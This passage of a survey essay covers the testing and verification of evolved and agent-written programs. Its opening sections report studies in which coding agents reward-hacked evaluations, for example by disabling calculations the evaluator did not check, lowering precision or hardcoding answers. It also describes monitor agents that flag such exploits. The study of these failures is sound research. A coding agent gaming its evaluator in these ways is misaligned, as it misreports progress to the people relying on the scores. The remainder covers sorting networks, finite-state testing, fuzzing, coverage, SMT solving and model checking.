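Two studies of coding agents do give rates. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the SpecBench team, measured how often a search improves the score it can see without improving the result people want. The agents worked on 43 kernels and on ten problems that called for good approximate solutions, such as scheduling and packing. At each step an agent edited the code and ran the visible evaluation, and a tree search selected which candidates to continue with. For kernels, the visible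 score was the kernel's own speed, and the real gowas the training speed of a whole neural network that used it. For the other problems, the visible score covered a few test cases and the real one covered a full, hidden set. Each of three language models worked under five set-ups, with three trials of 100 steps per task, for a total of 2,385 searches.

Zhao and colleagues counted a search as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the real one didn't. By this measure, 73.8% of the kernel searches and 46.8% of the others were reward hacking. Under the basic set-up, the rates for the three models were:

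| Model | Kernels | Scheduling, packing and similar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

These figures include much that most people wouldn't call cheating. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of the training time. Doubling its speed saves only 1% of the total, and a small slowdown elsewhere can cancel that out. The search would then count as reward hacking even though the kernel really is twice as fast. On the scheduling and packing problems, the measure includes ordinary overfitting, where a program performs better on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. Some of the kernels did contain real exploits. An agent could disable the calculations needed for training, which the visible evaluation didn't check, or lower the numerical precision of the entire system.

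The problem grew as the searches went on. After ten steps, the share of kernel tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points, and after 100 steps by 57.8 points. One would expect this if the search finds most of the real improvements early and then keeps selecting on the score.

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues also read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database program passed all its visible tests, each of which covered a single feature, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features. In a sense it failed because it had too little shared state, since the code for each type of query kept its own record of tables and columns, and what one part did wasn't recorded in the others.

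Such failures could also be worse on larger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Neither study compares programs with and without memory. Measuring the effect of memory would require running the same search twice with the same evaluator, once with stored values available and once without, and counting the hacks in each.

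### Detecting reward hacks during the search

A hack does more harm in an evolutionary search than in a single program, because a high score makes the hacked program a parent of later candidates. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, therefore added a second agent that reads each candidate's code after scoring. If this agent flags the code as exploiting the evaluator, the candidate can't become a parent.

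They tested this on the standard problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With the stronger of two models, the second agent rejected 16.6% of candidates when the search agents could consult a database of earlier attempts, and about 8% when they couldn't. It rejected none from the weaker model. They ran each set-up only twice, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

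Without the second agent, the stronger model's highest recorded scores were above 10¹⁰. Simple geometry shows that these are impossible. The circles don't overlap, so their total area is at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are equal, so it can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 after the search, and the best remaining score was 2.63599, exactly the same as the best score with the second agent. They say that detection improved the stronger model's results, but their figures don't show a gain over this simple filter. However, few problems have such a simple upper limit, and a hack that produced a false score of 2.7 would have passed the filter. The researchers also don't report how often the second agent was wrong.

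*EvilGenie* (2025) compared several ways of detecting hacks on programming problems where agents could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. A language model that judged the code was very effective in clear-cut cases, and hidden tests added little. In SpecBench, hidden tests exposed large failures. The two results are compatible because a judge can recognise a lookup table or an edited test file by reading the code, while a database whose parts don't work together may look like an honest attempt, and only a test that combines the parts will show the fault.

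Asking an agent to check its own work gave mixed results. In the study of self-improving agents, Zhao and colleagues sometimes showed the model its search history and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Doing this whenever the visible score improved cut the rate of exploitation on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on the scheduling and packing problems the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. Running the check with a 15% chance after each step also helped on kernels, but chances of 10% and 20% did not, so the method seems unreliable.

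AlphaEvolve's users have another safeguard, a critique agent that scans the evaluation function before the search for patterns that have led to hacks. Bäuerle and colleagues found that it caught common problems, but new hacks still appeared during the searches. Many of the mathematicians ran a short trial, looked at what the search had exploited, and started again with a corrected evaluation function.

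It's also unclear whether better models will reduce the problem or make it worse. In the circle experiment, only the stronger model produced hacks, whereas in SpecBench the stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a series of agents produced by repeated rewriting of their own code, and found that later agents hacked less on kernel tasks that were not used to select them. The study could not determine which rewrites were responsible. The results may disagree partly because the studies count different things. The circle experiment counts code that exploits the evaluator, which takes some skill to write, while SpecBench's gap also includes badly built software, which weaker models produce more of.

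## What tests can establish with and without memory

Hidden tests exposed the lookup-table compiler and the database whose parts didn't work together, but a program that passes every hidden test can still be wrong on some other input. For some programs, though, a modest number of tests is enough to prove them correct.

A sorting network, for example, is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the values in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. A network for three numbers can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. It makes the same comparisons in the same order whatever the input, has no loops, and stores nothing from one input to the next.

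Testing a 16-input network on all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists of 0s and 1s establishes whether it sorts every list of numbers, even though 16 different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders. This follows from the zero-one principle, which states that a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of numbers. If a network fails on some list and puts a 9 before a 4, we can replace every input number above 4 with a 1 and every other number with a 0. Each comparison then either has the same result as before or involves two equal values, in which case swapping them makes no difference. The output therefore has a 1 where the 9 was and a 0 where the 4 was, so the network also fails on this list of 0s and 1s. For example, the three-number network without its last comparison turns 1, 1, 0 into 1, 0, 1, so one of the eight possible tests reveals the fault.

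In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks for 16 inputs. He also evolved the test inputs, favouring those that the current networks got wrong. The best network used 61 comparisons, one more than the best design known at the time. The 65,536 tests can check such a network completely, even though evolution produced it.

An ordinary sorting routine can choose its next step based on the results of earlier comparisons, and the principle doesn't apply to routines that do. An `if` is enough to cause a fault that the tests miss, even without a loop. Suppose a routine uses one to return the list unchanged when the first three numbers are strictly decreasing, and sorts correctly otherwise. Three numbers that are all 0 or 1 can't be strictly decreasing, so the routine passes all 65,536 tests but fails on 16, 15, 14 and so on down to 1.

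Loops add the problem of length, because a routine that accepts lists of any length might sort every list up to the longest one in the test set and fail on longer ones. For any finite set of tests, some looping routine passes them all and fails on other inputs. But some loops don't make testing harder once the length is fixed. Bubble sort, in its simplest form, repeatedly compares neighbouring values in an order that depends only on the length of the list. For 16 numbers it unrolls into a network of 120 comparisons, which the 65,536 tests can check.

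### A fault behind twenty inputs

Memory can hide a fault behind a long sequence of inputs. This program receives one bit at a time and works like a combination lock:

```
if s < 20 and bit == code[s]:  s = s + 1
else:                          s = 0
return s == 20
```

The list `code` holds a combination of 20 bits, and `s` counts how many have arrived correctly. This count starts at 0 and has 21 possible values, so it fits in five bits of memory. The program returns False until someone enters the whole combination. A tester who doesn't know the combination and resets the program before each attempt may have to try all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, which takes about 21 million input bits. A stateless function of one bit needs two tests, one with 0 and one with 1.

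This comparison slightly overstates the difficulty that memory adds, because a stateless function that receives all 20 bits at once can be just as hard to test. If x is the number of 1s among the 20 bits, a single ReLU unit can compute max(0, x − 19), which is zero unless every bit is 1. The number of tests a stateless system needs depends on the size of one input, which the tester knows. For a stateful system, it also depends on how many earlier inputs can affect the output, so a tester who doesn't know the length of the lock's combination can't tell when to stop.

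### Complete tests for machines with few states

Edward Moore proved a general version of this in 1956. For any finite-state machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that gives the same results in that experiment but different results in some other experiment. For example, a machine that returns False throughout a 1,000-bit experiment may always return False, or it may be a lock with a 1,001-bit combination.

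If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, however, a method described by M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 gives a complete set of tests. The method starts from a specification in the form of a finite-state machine with n states, and assumes that the system under test is deterministic, has at most m states and can return to its starting state on command. The tester brings the system to each state in the specification and applies every input there, then applies short input sequences that distinguish the states, to check that the system has arrived in the right one. If m is larger than n, the tester also inserts every sequence of up to m − n further inputs before this last check, in case a fault appears only after the system has passed through the extra states.

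If the parity program from earlier reports s after every bit and has no more than two states, three tests totalling eight bits can prove it correct for strings of every length. The tests are 00, 100 and 110, and the correct outputs are 0, 0 for the first, 1, 1, 1 for the second and 1, 0, 0 for the third. Any two-state program that passes outputs 0 when it reads a 0 in its starting state. After a 1, it outputs 1 when it reads a 0, so the 1 must have moved it to the other state. The remaining outputs show in the same way where each input leads from each state. The faulty version with OR in place of XOR fails the third test. A program that goes wrong only at the fourth bit passes all three, but it needs more than two states.

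The total number of inputs grows at most in proportion to

n² · m · k^(m − n + 1).

Suppose the counter with 60 states has two inputs, "count" and "hold". If the tester knows that the system has no more than 60 states, the formula gives 432,000 inputs. Allowing for ten extra states raises this to about 516 million, and allowing for twenty, to about 600 billion. For the lock, a tester whose specification is "always return False" has n = 1 and m = 21, which gives 44 million inputs, about twice the 21 million bits it takes to try every combination.

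An evolved program may have far more possible states. A single 32-bit register can hold over four billion values, and for m that large the formula gives a number with more than a billion digits. The method is practical only if someone can show that the program can reach just a few states, and tests alone cannot show this because of Moore's result.

### Resets and the order of tests

Each of the three parity tests also requires a reset beforehand. Without resets, the input 1 gives 1 the first time and 0 the second. The order of tests doesn't affect the results for a stateless system, but it may for a stateful one, and ten tests can run in 3,628,800 different orders.

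Some evolved programs rely on the order in which tests are run. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, evolved programs that compute the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, with one test for each number. Langdon always ran the tests in order, starting from test 0. The programs could use a function that looks up their own answer to an earlier test. For example, a call that looks up test 1 with a default value of 0 returns 0 during tests 0 and 1, and the program's answer to test 1 in every later test.

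A reset between tests has to clear everything that survives a run, including the evaluator's own memory. Otherwise a program may pass by reusing a leftover answer, as apparently happened with Sakana AI's kernels. Resets can also hide faults, because testers who always restart a system never see how it behaves after a week of running. And if every test begins with the same inputs, programs can evolve to recognise them, as Ofria's Avida organisms did.

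Testing a single copy of a system without resetting it may never show everything the system can do. Suppose a controller uses its first reading to set whether it treats its sensor's values as Celsius or Fahrenheit, and never changes that setting. A tester who cannot reset the controller will see it work in only one of the two modes, however long the test lasts.

### What testing can show about a network

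A feedforward network has no states to explore, but it may have too many possible inputs to test them all. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Even the largest test set covers a negligible share of them, and the same would be true for a stateless program that reads the same images.

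Statistical testing is simpler for a network that keeps no state between inputs. Suppose such a network makes no errors on 10,000 images drawn independently from those it will process in use. We can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.03%, because a network with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors on the test.

Testers have to sample whole runs of a controller with memory, because 10,000 consecutive sensor readings from one run aren't 10,000 independent tests. If 10,000 independent runs of ten seconds end without a fall, the chance of a fall in ten seconds is below 0.03%, with the same confidence as before. That bound doesn't cover the eleventh second. For both systems, the calculation assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the sample, and it doesn't rule out rare failures.

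### Errors that disappear inside a program

A test can also run faulty code and still pass. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, give the example of a function that should add 2 to a positive number x and then return the remainder after division by 4. It mistakenly multiplies x by 3 instead of adding 2. For x = 4, the faulty function returns 0 and the correct one returns 2. For x = 5, the intermediate value is 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3. The mistake doesn't change the result for any odd x, so tests using only odd numbers would never reveal it.

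Langdon measured how often disturbances vanish before reaching the output in ten evolved Fibonacci programs. The programs were expression trees of 771 to 131,159 operations and inputs, and five of them gave all 20 numbers correctly. In each of the 20 tests, Langdon replaced the value at every point in every tree, one at a time, with a random 32-bit integer and checked whether the final answer changed. Of more than 9.7 million replacements, 99.7% had no effect.

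Langdon attributes this to the same loss of information that turns long loop-free random programs into constants. Each extra level of nesting between the disturbance and the output cut the chance of seeing an effect by 18% to 28%. Over 20 levels, this leaves a chance of 0.1% to 2%.

Langdon also tried adding just 1 to each value. When such a disturbance died out at the same point in all 20 tests, that point was the lookup function about 80% of the time and a multiplication by zero otherwise. The lookup returns the same default value for every invalid test number, so changing one invalid number to another has no effect. But the answers it retrieved from earlier tests were always undisturbed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far an error would spread from one test to the next through stored values, which is the thing we would most want to know about a program with memory. Stored values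 can also preserve an error until a test catches it, as they do in the parity program.

Errors can also vanish in programs without memory. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon generated random formulas with up to 750,000 additions and multiplications. Even with 1,501 tests, small changes deep inside the formulas rarely affected the results, because rounding removed the difference. *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* describes a similar effect when random changes were made to a human-written image-processing program in C. More than 53% of the altered versions compiled and gave identical output. Almost no changes more than 30 nested function calls deep had any visible effect, excluding those that triggered the program's own error checks.

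These experiments used artificial changes, and real faults seem to behave differently. Jahangirova and colleagues studied 386 real faults from six Java projects, each with a corrected version for comparison. In 258,372 runs of single functions, no fault altered an internal value without also changing the result. In many of these functions, the faulty line was so close to the end that any error had to affect the result. When the researchers planted artificial faults instead, errors disappeared before reaching the result in 3.7% of runs.

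Errors vanished more often when the researchers ran a whole program (a tool that compresses JavaScript code) and checked only its final output. This happened in 60 of 528 runs (11.4%), although a single fault accounted for 41 of the 60. The researchers didn't compare values inside loops, so they would have missed any error that arose and disappeared within one.

The results suggest that the distance between a fault and the output matters more than whether the program has memory. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate results when testing a whole system. This is harder for an evolved program because often nobody knows what its intermediate values should be.

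### Evolved programs on unseen tests

Benchmarks for evolved programs usually hold back some tests until the search is over. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) collected about 900 evolved programs that had passed all their training tests for 24 exercises from introductory programming courses. Only 65% also passed all the held-back tests.

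The researchers then simplified the programs automatically. Their method removes random pieces of a program and keeps each removal if the results on the training tests stay the same. After 10,000 attempts per program, most programs had shrunk to half their size or less, and the share that passed the unseen tests had risen to 76%. Simplifying a failing program fixed it about a third of the time, while simplifying a successful program broke it about 1% of the time.

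Simplification is designed to leave a program's results on the training tests unchanged, so those tests can't show whether it helps. The removed pieces affected results only on other inputs. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that large programs contain many special-purpose parts that fit individual training tests instead of capturing the underlying rule. Later work, such as *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019), simplifies programs before running the unseen tests.

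The number of training tests also makes a large difference. Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, ran 100 searches for each of several set-ups on three of the exercises. "Small or Large" labels a number as small if below 1,000 and large if 2,000 or more. "Grade" turns an exam score into a letter, using four given thresholds. "Count Odds" counts the odd numbers in a list.

| Exercise | Training tests | Searches that passed the training tests | Searches that passed 1,000 unseen tests |
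|---|---|---|---|
| Small or Large | 25 | 94% | 2% |
| Small or Large | 200 | 89% | 43% |
| Grade | 25 | 83% | 4% |
| Grade | 200 | 93% | 45% |
| Count Odds | 25 | 43% | 28% |
| Count Odds | 200 | 83% | 81% |

Count Odds is the only one of the three that requires going through a list, and its programs did best on unseen tests. In the study by Helmuth and colleagues, which used a different programming language, all eight programs that passed the training tests for Count Odds also passed the unseen ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if loops were the main reason evolved programs fail on new inputs.

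The type of output may explain the difference. A wrong program can easily give the right label by luck when there are only three, but it is much less likely to give the right count for a long list that way. The earlier survey by Sobania and colleagues also found that programs with true-or-false outputs often did badly on unseen tests. Tests can also miss a slightly wrong threshold. If a program uses 990 instead of 1,000 as its limit, and the tests are random numbers from a range of 20,000, then about 90% of the time a set of 200 tests will include none of the ten numbers it gets wrong. Three exercises are too few to separate these explanations, or to show that loops help.

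The pass mark here is also much stricter than is usual for networks. A program fails if it gets even one of the 1,000 unseen tests wrong. A network that is right 99.9% of the time would be considered very accurate, but it would have only about a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests if they were independent.

*MTGP* also tried metamorphic tests, which compare a program's outputs on related inputs without anyone having to work out the correct answers. For example, raising the exam score must never lower the grade. *MTGP* added 800 such tests to the 200 ordinary ones. Among searches that passed training, the share that also passed the unseen tests rose from 48% to 62% on both Grade and Small or Large, and from 98% to 100% on Count Odds. With fewer ordinary tests, metamorphic tests helped in most set-ups but not all. Metamorphic tests also work for networks, since a slightly brighter photograph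 of a cat should still get the label "cat".

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes, hangs and other obvious failures. It doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, so it normally misses wrong answers that cause no obvious failure. Because loops may never end, it also needs a time limit, but a run that exceeds the limit may be endless or just slow.

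Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and modify it to make more inputs, which is itself an evolutionary search. Whether this helps with the combination lock depends on how the lock is written. If it checks the 20 bits with 20 nested `if` statements, each correct bit reaches a new statement, and the fuzzer needs two tries on average to find the next bit. It then opens the lock after about 40 tries instead of up to a million.

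The three-line version has only two branches, and a few random bits are enough to run both. After that, a fuzzer that keeps track only of branches gets no sign that it is making progress, because the progress is in the stored value s. If it also tracks s, it is back to about 40 tries. But tracking every stored value doesn't work for a program with many registers, where almost every run produces a new combination. Someone has to decide which values matter, and this is difficult if nobody understands the program. (A solver that analyses the code can sometimes calculate the combination directly.)

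Networks allow a different kind of guided search, in which a tester who has the weights calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, then changes the pixels in the direction that leads towards a wrong label. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use such methods to produce adversarial examples, images that look unchanged to a person but receive a different label. An `if` statement or a whole-number counter usually provides no such direction. This gives numerical networks an advantage over discrete programs, but it has little to do with memory, since the same calculation works on an unrolled recurrent network.

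### Coverage

Coverage measures how much of a system the tests have exercised. For programs, this is commonly the share of lines run or the share of branches taken. For the three-line lock, both reach 100% after a few bits, long before a test finds the combination.

The first such measure for networks, introduced in 2017, was neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. With a threshold of zero, the single test x = 3 gives the network max(0, 2x + 1) full coverage, but it doesn't check any x below −½, where the output is always 0. Finer measures divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach.

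A more recent measure, NLC, is based on how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together, without thresholds or sections. Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower it. If a unit outputs 10 and −10 in two tests, the variance is 100. Two further tests that give 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives a final value of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. These networks had no memory, so the dependence on order came entirely from the measure.

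Evidence that high coverage finds faults in networks is weak. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites early experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage and either a network's performance or its resistance to adversarial attacks. It adds that a test set may achieve high coverage only because it has the same biases as the training data. If all the training photographs show cows on grass, a test set of cows on grass may activate every unit that the network uses for cows without testing whether the network recognizes a cow on a beach.

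Kim and colleagues argue that a test set's coverage is distinct from its ability to reveal faults. A set of only unusual images may reveal many faults while exercising little of the network. They do mention one measure that correlates strongly with fault detection. It is based on how well the tests cover combinations of features in the inputs, not on the network's units.

One can also judge a set of tests by planting faults, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign in a program, and counting how many the tests detect. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to networks by mislabelling some of the training data, removing a layer or changing the trained network directly. Almost any large test set contains at least one image that an altered network gets wrong, so the number of detected faults is a poor measure of the test set's quality. *DeepMutation* therefore counts,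 for each altered network, how many categories contain a test image that the original network labels correctly and the altered one mislabels.

Programs present the opposite difficulty, because many planted changes go undetected. An undetected change may be a fault that the tests miss, or it may make no difference on any input. When computation is unbounded, Rice's theorem rules out any general method for telling which is the case.

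Recurrent networks need measures that also cover their stored values. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, cites several methods designed for them. One approach divides the range of each stored number into intervals, then counts the combinations of intervals the tests reach and the moves between combinations they trigger. The cart-pole controller stores three numbers, so ten intervals for each give 1,000 combinations and up to a million moves between them. Tests in a simulator could cover these fairly thoroughly if the controller can reach them. A recurrent network with 64 stored numbers has 10⁶⁴ combinations, so testers first have to compress the stored numbers into a few summary values. The network may respond differently to the same input in two states that share a summary.

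## Proving that an evolved program is correct

A proof of correctness covers every input, whereas even tests with very good coverage leave most inputs untried. A computer can often find the proof automatically if the program is short and has no loops.

### Turning code into a formula

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, evolved a program that computes the average of two whole numbers, rounded down. They checked the candidates with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a given logical formula true. One early candidate used the obvious method:

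```
R = X + Y
R = R >> 1
```

The operation `>> 1` shifts a number's bits one place to the right, which halves the number and drops any remainder. To turn this program into a formula, we give each new value its own name, write each assignment as an equation, and add the claim that the result is wrong:

R₁ = X + Y, and R₂ = R₁ >> 1, and R₂ ≠ the true average.

The solver then looks for values of X and Y that make all three parts true. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves that there are none, the program is correct for every input.

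This candidate failed on large inputs because the sum overflowed. With eight-bit numbers, which go up to 255, 200 + 100 comes out as 44, so the program returns 22 instead of 150. The next candidate halved the numbers before adding them:

```
T = X >> 1
R = Y >> 1
R = T + R
```

This can't overflow, but the solver found that it is wrong when both inputs are odd. For 3 and 5, it adds 1 and 2 and returns 3 instead of 4. A later candidate passed:

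```
R = X and Y
T = X xor Y
T = T >> 1
R = R + T
```

Here `and` keeps the bits set in both numbers, and `xor` keeps the bits set in only one of them. In binary, 3 is 011 and 5 is 101, so R starts as 001, or 1, and T starts as 110, or 6. Halving T gives 3, and 1 + 3 = 4. The method always works because X + Y equals twice the shared bits plus the unshared ones.

Trying every pair of 32-bit inputs would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second. A solver can instead treat each bit as a true-or-false variable and rule out huge numbers of pairs with a single deduction. Katz and Peled report that such checks are easy even with 128-bit variables. But the general problem is NP-complete, so other loop-free programs of similar length could take the solver too long to check.

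Katz and Peled also kept the counterexamples from earlier candidates and ran new candidates on them, a method known as counterexample-driven genetic programming. Running a few tests is faster than calling the solver, and the number of tests passed gives the search a smoother score than the solver's result alone. The method also makes gaps in the tests much harder to exploit, because if a wrong program passes all the current tests, the solver finds an input on which it fails, and that input becomes a new test.

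### Two processes that share memory

The same researchers evolved programs with loops and memory for the mutual exclusion problem, which Edsger Dijkstra described and solved in 1965. Two processes run forever and occasionally need something that only one may use at a time, such as a printer. The code that uses it is called the critical section. The researchers evolved the code that each process runs just before and after its critical section. This code could use a few bits of memory that both processes can read and change.

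Testing is weak here because the processes can take their steps in any order and because a test can't distinguish an endless wait from a long one. Katz and Peled therefore used model checking, which explores every state that a finite system can reach. If two processes can each be at ten places in their code and they share three bits, the system has at most 10 × 10 × 2³ = 800 states. An endless wait shows up as a cycle of states that the system can repeat forever without letting the waiting process in.

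The specification consisted of these requirements, with either the fourth or the stricter fifth applying in a given search:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | The processes are never in the critical section together |
| Progress | A process that has left the critical section eventually finishes its exit code |
| No contest | A process that tries to enter while the other stays away eventually gets in |
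| No deadlock | If both processes try to enter, at least one eventually gets in |
| No starvation | Every process that tries to enter eventually gets in |

An ordinary model checker answers only yes or no, which gives a search little guidance. Katz and Peled's version graded each property on four levels:

1. No run satisfies the property.
2. Some runs satisfy it and others don't.
3. A run can violate it only by passing up infinitely many chances to satisfy it.
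4. Every run satisfies it.

They gave no credit for the "eventually" properties unless mutual exclusion held, because otherwise a program that let both processes into the critical section at any time could have scored well. Longer programs also lost a few points.

Each search started with 150 random programs and ran for at most 2,000 iterations. In every iteration, it picked five programs, made 150 mutants from them, and kept five of the 155, favouring those with higher scores. One search with three shared bits found this solution:

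```
A[me] = 1
while A[other] == 1:
    while A[2] == me:
        A[me] = 0
    A[me] = 1
(critical section)
A[2] = me
A[me] = 0
```

The processes are numbered 0 and 1, and `me` and `other` stand for these numbers. A process sets its own bit, A[0] or A[1], to request entry. The third bit, A[2], records which process was last inside. If both request entry, the one that was last inside clears its own bit and waits until the other has entered and left.

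An ancestor of this program lacked the line that sets A[2], and one process could wait forever. A mutation added the line, which slightly lowered the score because it lengthened the program and was not yet useful. A later mutation changed the inner loop to read A[2], and the program satisfied the whole specification.

The result is similar to Dekker's classic algorithm. After Katz and Peled allowed small differences between the two processes, the search also found two algorithms that they consider arguably simpler than Peterson's classic algorithm. With more bits and stricter rules about which bits a process could change or wait on, it found one similar to an algorithm by Kessels.

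These programs loop, store values and run forever, yet the model checker proved them correct for every run and every order of steps. Loops and memory therefore do not prevent a complete proof when a system has few enough states.

### When the number of processes can vary

The proof covers exactly two processes. Many algorithms must work for any number of processes, or for lists of any length, and each size gives a different finite system. Katz and Peled point out that model checking is undecidable for such families of systems in general, even for a single fixed property.

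A model checker can still check the systems with two, three and four processes completely, but this leaves the system with five unchecked. Model checking then becomes a form of testing in which each test covers every possible run at one size, but only some sizes are tested. In some special cases, researchers have proved that an algorithm that works up to a certain size works at every size, but no such rule exists for arbitrary problems.

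Katz and Peled used this kind of testing on alpha-core, an existing protocol that lets groups of processes agree to act together. Each process may have several joint actions to choose from, and the protocol has to work for any number of processes and actions. Katz and Peled wrote the arrangement of processes as code and evolved it, rewarding arrangements that came closer to making the protocol violate its specification. The search found an arrangement that exposed a real error in the protocol.

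They then evolved the protocol itself, checking each version against the arrangements that had defeated earlier ones. The repair changed one line. The original code lowered a counter whenever it was above zero, and the new code lowered it only if the message's sender belonged to a particular set. The repaired protocol worked on the collected arrangements, which is strong evidence that it is correct but does not prove that it works on all the others.

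### Loops without a fixed limit

Bounded model checking unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and gives the resulting loop-free program to a solver. If a loop goes through a list of 100 numbers, the solver can check 100 copies of its body for all possible values of those numbers. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (David, Kroening and Lewis, 2015) notes that this determines whether a program can reach an error when its loops and recursion have constant limits and its arrays have constant sizes. Without such limits, the solver can miss an error that occurs only after more repetitions than were unrolled.

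Proving a loop correct for any number of passes requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. This program adds up the first n odd numbers and should return n²:

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + 2*i + 1
    i = i + 1
return s
```

For n = 4, it adds 1, 3, 5 and 7 and returns 16. The invariant is s = i², together with i ≤ n. The proof has three parts, assuming n is a whole number and not negative:

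- **Start:** Both i and s are 0, so s = i² and i ≤ n.
- **One pass:** If s = i² before the pass, the new s is i² + 2i + 1, which equals (i + 1)², the square of the new i. The pass happens only if i < n, so the new i is at most n.
- **Exit:** The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, it follows that i = n and s = n².

None of these parts contains a loop, so a solver can check each one, and together they cover every n.

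Suppose we test the program on every n from 0 to 100 instead. It passes all 101 tests, but so does a faulty version whose loop adds 2i + 1 + ⌊i/100⌋, where the last term is i divided by 100 and rounded down. That term is zero until i reaches 100, which first happens when n = 101. The faulty version then returns 10,202 instead of 10,201. A proof of the faulty version with the same invariant fails at the second part, because the extra term breaks the equation at i = 100.

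The invariant shows that the answer is right if the loop stops, but not that it stops. To prove that it stops, we need a ranking function, a quantity that is a positive whole number whenever another pass begins and gets smaller with every pass. n − i works here because it falls by one each time and can't fall forever. Nobody has found such a quantity for the Collatz loop.

One can also prove that a loop never stops by finding a set of non-stopping states that it can't leave, as in the busy beaver proof. If the Collatz loop's condition is changed to n ≠ 0, the positive whole numbers are such a set.

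The proof for the odd-number program also assumes that numbers can be as large as necessary. If s is an unsigned 32-bit number, the program returns 0 for n = 65,536, because 65,536² is 2³², which wraps around to 0. A solver that models the bits finds this error, but testing values of n up to 100 doesn't.

### Evolving the proof

A person or a tool has to find the invariant, and by Rice's theorem no method can do this for every correct program. Invariants can also be hard to guess for evolved code, because nobody chose the stored values for a purpose.

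David and colleagues treated invariants and ranking functions, which they needed for the proofs, as small loop-free programs, and used genetic programming as one of three search methods run in parallel to find them. When a candidate failed, they added the counterexample to the tests and continued evolving the same population, since programs that had passed the earlier tests would probably pass most of the enlarged set.

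With a limit of three minutes per problem, their system solved 75 of 96 problems, including 35 of the 47 about whether a program stops and 18 of the 20 about whether it can reach an error. In 31% of cases, genetic programming returned an answer before the other methods did. Over all the runs, finding candidates took 86% of the time and checking them took 14%.

An evolved invariant may be as hard to read as any other evolved program, but nobody has to understand it because the solver checks it completely.

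### Checking each answer instead of the program

Some evolved programs are far too large for these methods. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe SATLUTION, a system in which language models evolve SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of C and C++. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Yu and colleagues checked the solvers' answers instead of proving the solvers correct.

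If a solver reports that a formula has a solution, it outputs the solution, which anyone can check by substituting the values. If it reports that there is none, it has to supply a proof. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b)" has no solution, because the first two conditions together require b to be true, whatever a is, and the third requires b to be false. Proofs for real formulas can be very long, but a separate and much simpler program can check each step.

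The search began with five solvers from a 2024 competition and ran for 70 cycles. Each new version first had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas. The system then checked each version's answers and proofs on a larger set of formulas and rejected any version with a wrong answer or an invalid proof. Eleven versions crashed on some formulas, 4 failed the answer or proof checks, and another 9 were correct but much slower.

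The best evolved solver solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used. The winner of that competition solved 334 on the same computers. No version that passed the checks gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

In an earlier trial without fixed rules about correctness, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 made the solver much slower. Some versions stopped early and guessed that a formula had a solution. The checks removed these versions, but a search that rewarded only speed could easily have favoured them.

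The solver's loops and stored values don't make an answer harder to check. However, the method guarantees only the answers that someone checks, and a solver may run out of time without giving an answer. The method also requires a task whose answers are easier to check than to find, so it doesn't suit a robot controller.

### Evolving code together with its proof

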